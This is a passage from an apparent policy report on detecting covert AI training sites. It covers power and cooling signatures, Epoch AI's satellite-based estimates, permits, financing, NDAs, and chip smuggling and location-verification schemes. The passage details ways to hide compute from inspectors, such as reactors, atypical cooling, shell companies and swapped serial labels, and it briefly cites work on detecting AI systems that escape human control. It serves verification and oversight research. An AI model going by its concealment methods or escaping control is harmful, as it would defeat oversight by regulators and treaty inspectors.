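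Even if an analyst knows that a site holds AI chips, its power draw gives only a rough idea of how much they compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests converting energy into an estimate of FLOP, but warns that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. For example, a site with 130 MW of computing hardware could hold roughly 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent of about 155,000 if it used newer chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. If the chips achieve between 20 and 60 percent of their peak, the site performs roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, an almost fivefold range. All of that computation could be inference rather than training. Readings taken inside the building might reveal more, but they require access.

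### Power from off the grid or from the military

Some states could use naval reactors instead of a utility. Scher and Thiergart write that at least 100 American naval reactors exist, each producing from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. They think that covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a divided training run would be "non-trivial" but feasible for a state. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which is a small part of what one such reactor can supply. But a state with naval reactors may not have any to spare. Most are in ships and submarines, and a navy that took some out of service might attract attention.

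*Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions another possibility, a data centre inside a power plant, where the plant would explain both the heavy electrical equipment and the heat. It is also becoming normal for data centres that operate openly to generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging this could make an off-grid site stand out less.

Generating power on site increases the heat a data center gives off. A small gas turbine turns perhaps 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so producing 130 MW means burning fuel at a rate of about 370 MW. The site then has to release nearly three times as much heat as the servers alone, much of it in very hot exhaust. Reactors waste a similar share. A state that goes off the grid therefore avoids leaving utility records that a foreign government probably couldn't read anyway, but it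 creates a larger thermal trace that the foreign government might be able to see. For a company hiding from its own regulator, the utility's records are the greater danger, so generating its own power might seem worthwhile, although a flight over the site could reveal the turbines.

If the site is underground, sensors may pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a way to confirm a suspicion, since the sensors have to be close by, and damping could hide the vibrations.

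### How small a site can analysts pick out?

Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks:

| Size (H100e) | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on far larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
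| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100e would be unusual in having a large cooling plant on a small building. It would need only about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But this assumes that the owner chooses the usual equipment for a data centre of that size. That equipment is usual because it is economical, and a state that cares more about secrecy than cost might choose something else.

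The power figures in the table will also fall as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, chips five and a half years newer than the H100 would need less than 10 MW to match 100,000 H100s, which need 130 MW. Judging by Colossus 2, the efficiency of large sites also seems to be improving, but more slowly.

There is little direct evidence for a limit near 10 MW. It comes from Joshua Clymer's software for spotting data centres in satellite photographs, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. A method that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen, and the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to 53 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The four sites were only 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so they provide little evidence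 about a 6 MW site. The result also does not measure what thermal images or fast power recordings would add.

A blind trial could settle much of this. A government knows where its own data centres are, including the military ones, so it could give analysts a region to search without telling them what is there. The region should contain mines, factories and cold stores as well as AI sites of about 1, 3, 6, 10 and 30 MW, some of them disguised and some with smoothed loads. In the first round, the analysts would use only data that a foreign intelligence service could get. In the second, they would also receive utility records. To show with 95 percent confidence that they find at least nine in ten sites of a given size, they would have to find 29 out of 29. The trial would also have to count the buildings they wrongly flagged, because inspectors could not use a method that found every 6 MW site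 but also flagged every supermarket.

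## Buildings, permits and money

A building's heat output and electricity use seldom show what it is for. Researchers who catalogue data centres learn more from permits, overhead images of construction, contractors' publicity and the owner's accounts. Lawful builders have little reason to hide most of this evidence, but a covert project would hide as much as it could, so these methods will probably work less well on secret sites than on the ordinary ones where people have tried them.

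### How Epoch AI finds a site and estimates its size

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually hear of sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then look for them in satellite images. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they looked through images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, and came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft one while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

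Unlike a warehouse or factory, an AI data centre combines cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so the operator needs an air-quality permit. The application often gives the number and power of the generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity can indicate a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install backup for much less than their peak power.

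Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how Epoch AI gets from photographs to an estimate of computing power:

1. **Dates.** Images show land clearing in November 2021. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by April 2024, six months after its roof was complete.
2. **Cooling.** One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and the industry's standard conversion (4,396 watts for every 3 gallons a minute) turns that into about 212 MW.
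3. **Computing power draw.** Epoch AI normally divides the cooling capacity by an overhead, because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 MW of IT power, well under half of what seven towers could cool, and does not explain the gap. Spare towers might account for some of it.
4. **Chips.** Epoch AI estimates which chips each company has bought over time and assumes that they enter service about three months after sale. For Google these are mostly TPUs, its own AI chips. Dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Their combined speed then gives the capacity in H100e.
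5. **Cost.** At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the three working buildings cost about $9 billion.

The choice of chip matters enormously:

| Omaha building | In service | IT power (MW) | Capacity added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 |

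All five buildings have the same power, but the last should have ten times the computing capacity of the first. An analyst who measured a secret building perfectly but didn't know which chips its owner had obtained could still be badly wrong about what it could train.

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it, though the model was tuned partly on those same cases. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For Stargate Abilene, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190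 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 American sites in November 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that these sites had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. A year later the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent. The nonprofit, which works mostly from public sources, had tripled its coverage in about a year. The 90 percent confidence interval is 30 to 79 percent, so the database could be missing between a fifth and more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

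The database is weakest below 100 MW, because news reports and other databases are more likely to miss smaller sites. This is a serious gap in the search for covert projects, since a site using the newest chips can match the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s with less than 100 MW. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

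Users are often unknown as well. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips at a Chinese site with the computing power of 123,000 H100s.

Permits are also harder to find outside the United States. For the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on satellite images and company disclosures. It treats water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks left by moving fans as signs that buildings are running. It also uses a local government's announcement that one building had passed a completion step in September 2026. So even in China a commercial site produces some paperwork, although officials can decide not to publish it.

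The Huawei site also shows that a state limited to less efficient chips has to hide a larger power supply for the same amount of computing. Its working buildings have 170 MW of IT power for 81,000 H100e, or about 2.1 kW per H100e. At that rate, 100,000 H100e would need 210 MW, about two and a half times as much as with the chips at Colossus 2.

### Checking announcements against photographs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what ordinary satellite photographs of two sites add to companies' own statements. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's database.

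The first was a 100 MW data centre that Khazna, an Emirati company, is building in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The author compared dated images of the site with the company's press releases. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement shows the site's outline and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The images also showed that Khazna's promise to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 was unrealistic, and the company later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

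At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the author identified equipment in images and compared it with public records. One substation looked about the same size as another that the local utility had listed at 150 MW, so the author inferred a similar capacity. The estimate was correct, but the utility had announced the figure five months before the date of the image, so this was not a blind test. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. Images can also be used to check compliance with permits. After the dispute over the site's gas turbines, xAI got permission for 15 permanent ones, and an October 2025 image shows 12.

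This is good evidence that photographs can expose a false statement about a known project. It doesn't show how often analysts would find an unknown one, because both companies had publicised their sites. The earliest Ajman image, taken five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and nobody could have guessed from it that a data centre was coming. The author concludes that such images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that analysts can use satellites to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

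For a government, recognising the right building in satellite images is harder than paying for the images. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million, though images at that price may not show enough detail. A large state also has its own satellites.

If someone reveals a location after the building is finished, analysts can still check archived satellite images from before the roof went on. The Federation's study suggests that the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the owner planned. A covert project therefore has to keep its location secret for as long as discovery would matter, not just during construction.

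### Who sees the money

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a covert site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion with the newest chips and $5 billion with actual H100s. About two-thirds would go on servers and networks, and the rest on land, buildings and electrical equipment. Splitting the project into twenty sites would not make it much cheaper, but each site would cost only about $250 million.

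Publicly traded companies have to report their capital spending and debt, but these reports combine many sites, and the totals are now so large that one site barely changes them. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $420 billion a year, so a $4 billion site would be about 1 percent of a year's spending. A large cloud company could hide the cost of such a site in accurate accounts. A smaller company would find this much harder, since its investors would want to know where the money went.

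Lenders may learn more than shareholders do. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company whose capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow has to use its savings or raise outside money, and a lender financing a particular data centre will want to know who has agreed to rent it. But the lender doesn't need to know what the customer trains, only that the customer can pay.

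Builders and suppliers often publicise their work. The engineering firm Gresham Smith says the main Colossus building has a floor area of 785,000 square feet, and a contractor for Meta's Hyperion says the site is five miles long and one mile wide. Epoch AI used both statements to check its own measurements. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a corporate report. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Contractors on a covert project could be required to keep silent, but each would still know about its own part of the work.

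Proposals for international agreements have paid little attention to the money. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found financial intelligence in only two. Scher and Thiergart include it in their list of verification methods because a covert project may leave a substantial financial trail. One difficulty is that buying servers is legal, so the payments may not look unusual. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, recommends using procurement records, budgets, contracts and regulatory filings where the spending is legitimate. Analysts use the same kind of material to uncover procurement fraud. For a hidden data centre, that would mean looking for purchases that don't fit the buyer's declared business.

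### Shell companies and non-disclosure agreements

American developers already keep many ordinary data centres secret from the public. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can conceal who is behind a project. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects in Virginia. In Wisconsin, Wisconsin Watch found that local officials had used NDAs to keep four of seven major projects secret. One was a Meta complex the size of 12 football fields in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people.

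Developers' motives for secrecy are mostly commercial. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that secrecy can get them better deals on land and subsidies, or let them make locations compete. Local opposition is another reason for secrecy. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate that such opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025.

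These arrangements don't hide a project from government altogether, since a local official usually signs the agreement, but that official may know very little about the project. The Texas Tribune reported that a developer sued Hood County, Texas, after the county rejected a plan that didn't say where the site would get its water. Even state officials in Texas want more information, according to *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy*. A planning office that knows the developer's name still has no particular reason to ask about AI training or call a national regulator.

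The federal government has also given up one way of connecting these local records. Quartz notes that in March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped requiring American companies to report their true owners. An investigator who found a shell company's name on a permit would now have to identify its owner some other way.

NDAs also make secrecy less suspicious, because a covert project that hides its developer's name will not stand out if most developers do the same. NDAs may become less common. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data centre projects for agencies under his control, and legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills against them. If developers routinely had to disclose their projects, one that refused would at least give officials a reason to look into it.

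### When the state pays

A state hiding a site from a foreign government can avoid most of this trail. It can pay from a classified budget, so there are no lenders, shareholders or published accounts. Its own engineers can build the site on a military base, as states have done for secret weapons plants. The biggest powers have defence budgets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a site costing $3 billion to $8 billion could fit under a broad budget heading. The higher figure is for chips as inefficient as those at Horinger.

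Foreign purchases are harder to hide than domestic ones. If the state buys generators, cooling equipment or chips abroad, the seller has a record of the order, which the seller's government may be able to demand. A state with a large industry of its own can buy most of the building equipment at home, although it may still have to import advanced chips. To detect domestic purchases, foreign intelligence services would depend on sources inside the programme or on recognising the building.

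### Watching data centres as banks watch customers

Rules against money laundering are a possible model for connecting these records. American banks must check who their customers are and report large cash transactions and suspicious activity to FinCEN. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out AI chips. Providers can calculate how much computing power each customer uses from the chip-hours they bill, and they would verify customers who use more than a set amount. They would also keep records and report to the US Commerce Department any customers who match a high-risk profile.

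A company that trains on its own chips has no provider to report it, so Egan and Heim suggest the rules might eventually cover in-house computing. A broader scheme could require reports from builders, utilities and equipment makers. An office that received all these reports could notice that a company with no known customers had ordered cooling for 100 MW, even if the builder and the equipment maker each saw nothing odd.

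Bank reporting has a mixed record. GAO, the US government's audit office, counted about 167 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's system, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises these rules, reports that only 11.7 percent of the tax agency's criminal investigations began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent with a cash transaction report. But ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) cites a report that found the agency's investigators used bank filings in nearly every financial crime case. The filings seem to be much more useful for investigating known suspects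 than for finding new ones.

An office for data centres would have far fewer reports to read. Banks file more than 28 million a year, but there are probably only hundreds or low thousands of data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Even if each produced a hundred reports, a modest staff with good software could follow them all. The office would have more trouble spotting sites of 5,000 chips, because their orders for generators and chillers would look like those of a hospital or an ordinary factory. It would also need the names of companies' owners, which FinCEN no longer collects from American companies.

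This makes the banking model promising for a government that wants to track companies on its own territory. The model has a flaw when used between rival states, because each government would run its own reporting office and could leave its military's orders out of the files it showed the other.

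## Chips: what smuggling shows about hiding hardware

A covert project can buy transformers and chillers from many suppliers, but only a few companies make the most capable AI chips. Governments have therefore relied on these companies' records more than on any other part of the paper trail. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. This smuggling is the best real test so far of whether anyone can hide AI hardware, because the smugglers had a lot of money at stake and American officials were trying to stop them.

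### The trail from foundry to data centre

An AI chip begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes Nvidia's. A packaging plant joins the chip to its memory, and a company such as Supermicro or Dell builds it into a server, often with seven others. The server may go straight to a data centre or pass through distributors and resellers first. Each company on the way keeps records for its own reasons:

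| Who keeps the record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging plant | How many chips they made, and for which designer | Whether the designer is a front for someone else |
| Chip designer | Who bought the chips first | Later resales |
| Server maker | Which servers went to which address | Whether the servers stayed there |
| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer | Who owns that buyer, if it is a shell company |
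| Customs offices | Declared contents, value and destination | What is really in the box |
| Data-centre operator | Where the chips are and who uses them | Little, but the operator may be the one hiding them |

The records near the top of the table are the best guide to totals because so few companies hold them. But even a foundry can be wrong about its customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that TSMC came under investigation for its part in making chips for Huawei. Chips are much harder to trace further down the table. Smugglers told reporters that they bought through shell companies abroad and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

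No single government can demand all these records. American officials have the most reach, because they can cut off a foreign company's supply of chips if it doesn't cooperate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, now requires foreign foundries, chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that someone will send them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

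### Counting chips that nobody declared

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100e, less than half of the middle figure. Epoch AI inferred the rest in two ways.

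The diversion method starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 H100e, and reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that became public

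A rough version of the sum shows which number matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the chips in the biggest case reached China, and between none and all of those in the second biggest. Taking the midpoints brings 282,000 down to about 191,000, and a further 20 percent reduction for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. The answer then depends on the last term:

| Share of smuggling that became public | Implied total (H100e) |
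|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this method, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table spans almost exactly the same range, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI's median of 25 percent for this rate draws on studies of tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its 90 percent range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. Epoch AI assumes a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

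The resale method starts at the other end, with people selling the chips in China. Selling them is legal there, so dealers advertise. One newspaper investigation in 2024 found more than 70 distributors and another found nearly 100 shops. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. For 2024 its ranges are 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The middle values on a logarithmic scale give

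75 dealers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

where 0.82 is the assumed share of chips that pass through dealers. For both years together, the full version gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This method avoids the detection rate, but a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer is hardly better knowledge. Epoch AI blends the two results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

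Two earlier estimates are in the same region. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, added up every source of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
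| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The last two estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. A single new case can also change the totals substantially. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

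### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up nearly 90% of the publicly alleged total. Most of the claims below are allegations.

In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a Southeast Asian company that was passing them on to China. They allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, that the buyer had no room to store or use so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows two of the conspirators moving serial-number labels from real equipment to dummy servers meant to fool inspectors.

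One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Patel reported that Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Taiwan has brought its own case. In August it indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly forging documents to cover up server exports to China (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

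Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI includes Megaspeed in its list only because of the missing 50,000. The gap could have causes other than smuggling, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

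Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections (The News International, 2026, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*). He has also told Congress that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). But he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up there, according to a senior Democrat cited in *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026). Huang had previously insisted there was "no evidence" of this.

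A week later the Justice Department contradicted him about Megaspeed. On 8 December it unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) names the executive as Shuwei Shao and reports that more than 1,000 servers were involved. If each held eight chips, the total would be some 8,000, well short of the missing 50,000. The indictment also charges Liaw and another former official of the server maker, so the two biggest cases may overlap more than they seemed to in April, when Epoch AI treated them as separate. If both totals include some of the same chips, the publicly alleged figure is too high.

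### What the customs figures show

Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. When one country exports a server to another, both record it, and the two records should roughly match. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending.

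Most of this mismatch arises because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, whereas China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and someone there sells it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. So the mismatch is evidence that a lot of servers reach China through other countries, which isn't illegal in itself. The customs category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers.

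The prices are more suspicious. Servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the article argues that only AI hardware costs that much. The jump came in 2026, and the article puts that year's shipments at $11 billion or more. But customs codes don't distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones, and Epoch AI notes that the American restrictions had loosened again on paper by then. The prices are good evidence that many of the machines are AI servers, but the public figures can't show whether they were shipped illegally.

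Nanos and colleagues also claim, from their own supply-chain data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or about 1.8 million H100e if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Both figures are far above Epoch AI's median, but the estimate by Nanos and colleagues includes most of 2026, and outsiders can't check their private data.

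Customs data can show that chips entered a country, but not who has them or what they are for. The data also depend on the importing state publishing honest figures. China had no obvious reason to disguise these imports, but a government equipping a secret project could leave its own purchases out of the data.

### How far the lesson carries

Smugglers got hundreds of thousands of advanced chips past American export enforcement, and investigators seem to have noticed many of them only afterwards, so sales records alone can't be relied on to expose a covert project. Epoch AI's interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, enough to fill thirteen sites of 100,000 H100e each. American intelligence agencies may have a better count. BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment made the case public, so the government may know about smuggling that it hasn't publicly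 alleged.

The shipments that prosecutors date to April and May 2025 became public within about a year. An inspector looking for a data centre could still use that information, since the building and its chips would probably still be there. But a training run of two to four months could have finished by then.

Going from smuggled chips to a hidden frontier-scale run is a much bigger step. All 660,000 H100e together could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks, but the evidence suggests that many of the chips are scattered among a large number of buyers. Dealers told reporters of customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described a single order of 2,000. A broker handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. To gather 100,000 chips in one place, a buyer would have to combine dozens of orders of that size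 or get most of the output of something like the alleged Supermicro scheme. That may have happened, but none of these cases shows that it did.

ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are fully usable in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, though it is unclear how well other engineers could do so. Large training runs break down often, so the lack of spare parts and support would hinder training, though it would not stop a state with good engineers.

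The smugglers hid the chips' destination from American officials, not from China's government. Once the chips were in China, their owners could run them in ordinary data centres where the local authorities could see them. Smuggling is therefore weak evidence about whether a Chinese company could hide a cluster from Beijing. It is closer to one state hiding hardware from another, but the buyers had less reason for secrecy than a state breaking a treaty would have, and the United States had no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

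The Supermicro allegations are relevant to domestic regulation because they concern people deceiving their own supplier and the American government about where servers were going. But the servers ended up out of the government's reach because they were sent abroad. A company secretly training a model at home would have to keep the chips where officials could search for them throughout the run.

American enforcement was also weak for most of this period. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double what BIS spent in a year on enforcing export controls. A treaty partner worried about secret training would presumably spend more. So the past rate of smuggling is a poor guide to how many chips would get through under a serious tracking system, though it does show what happens without one.

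### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would list the owner and location of every advanced chip, and its keepers would update it whenever either changed. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, which amounts to something like a registry. CNAS proposed a more modest version, in which exporters would have to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

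With a registry, an inspector can compare the chips a company bought with the chips it can show. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed worked this way and found a gap of 50,000 chips. Broken chips complicate the method. If owners scrapped just 1 percent of 20 million chips a year, inspectors would have 200,000 missing chips to explain, enough for two large covert sites. They could ask owners to hand over the dead chips, which would be tedious but not difficult. Chips that owners already have are harder to track, because a new registry would have to start from old sales records and whatever the owners chose to declare.

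Counting chips by hand is slow, so CNAS also wants chips to report roughly where they are. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can also delay a nearby chip's answer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer near Singapore could answer in its place.

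On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, or about half a percent of the world's 20 million. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

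The customer runs the software, so a smuggler can switch it off. The warning sign would then be a chip that stops reporting, but chips also stop reporting when they break or lose their connection, so someone would have to go and look. CNAS answers that knowing which chips have disappeared would still point investigators to the exporter and the buyers who handled them. That would help with a scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro, because a dummy server can't sign a message with a real chip's key. In that scheme, moving a label was supposedly enough to make a dummy server pass for a real one.

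Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian branch, worries that the new American rules risk "vilifying an entire region" and says that customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he would gladly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helped his customers get approval, and others probably would too, because they need Nvidia's chips.

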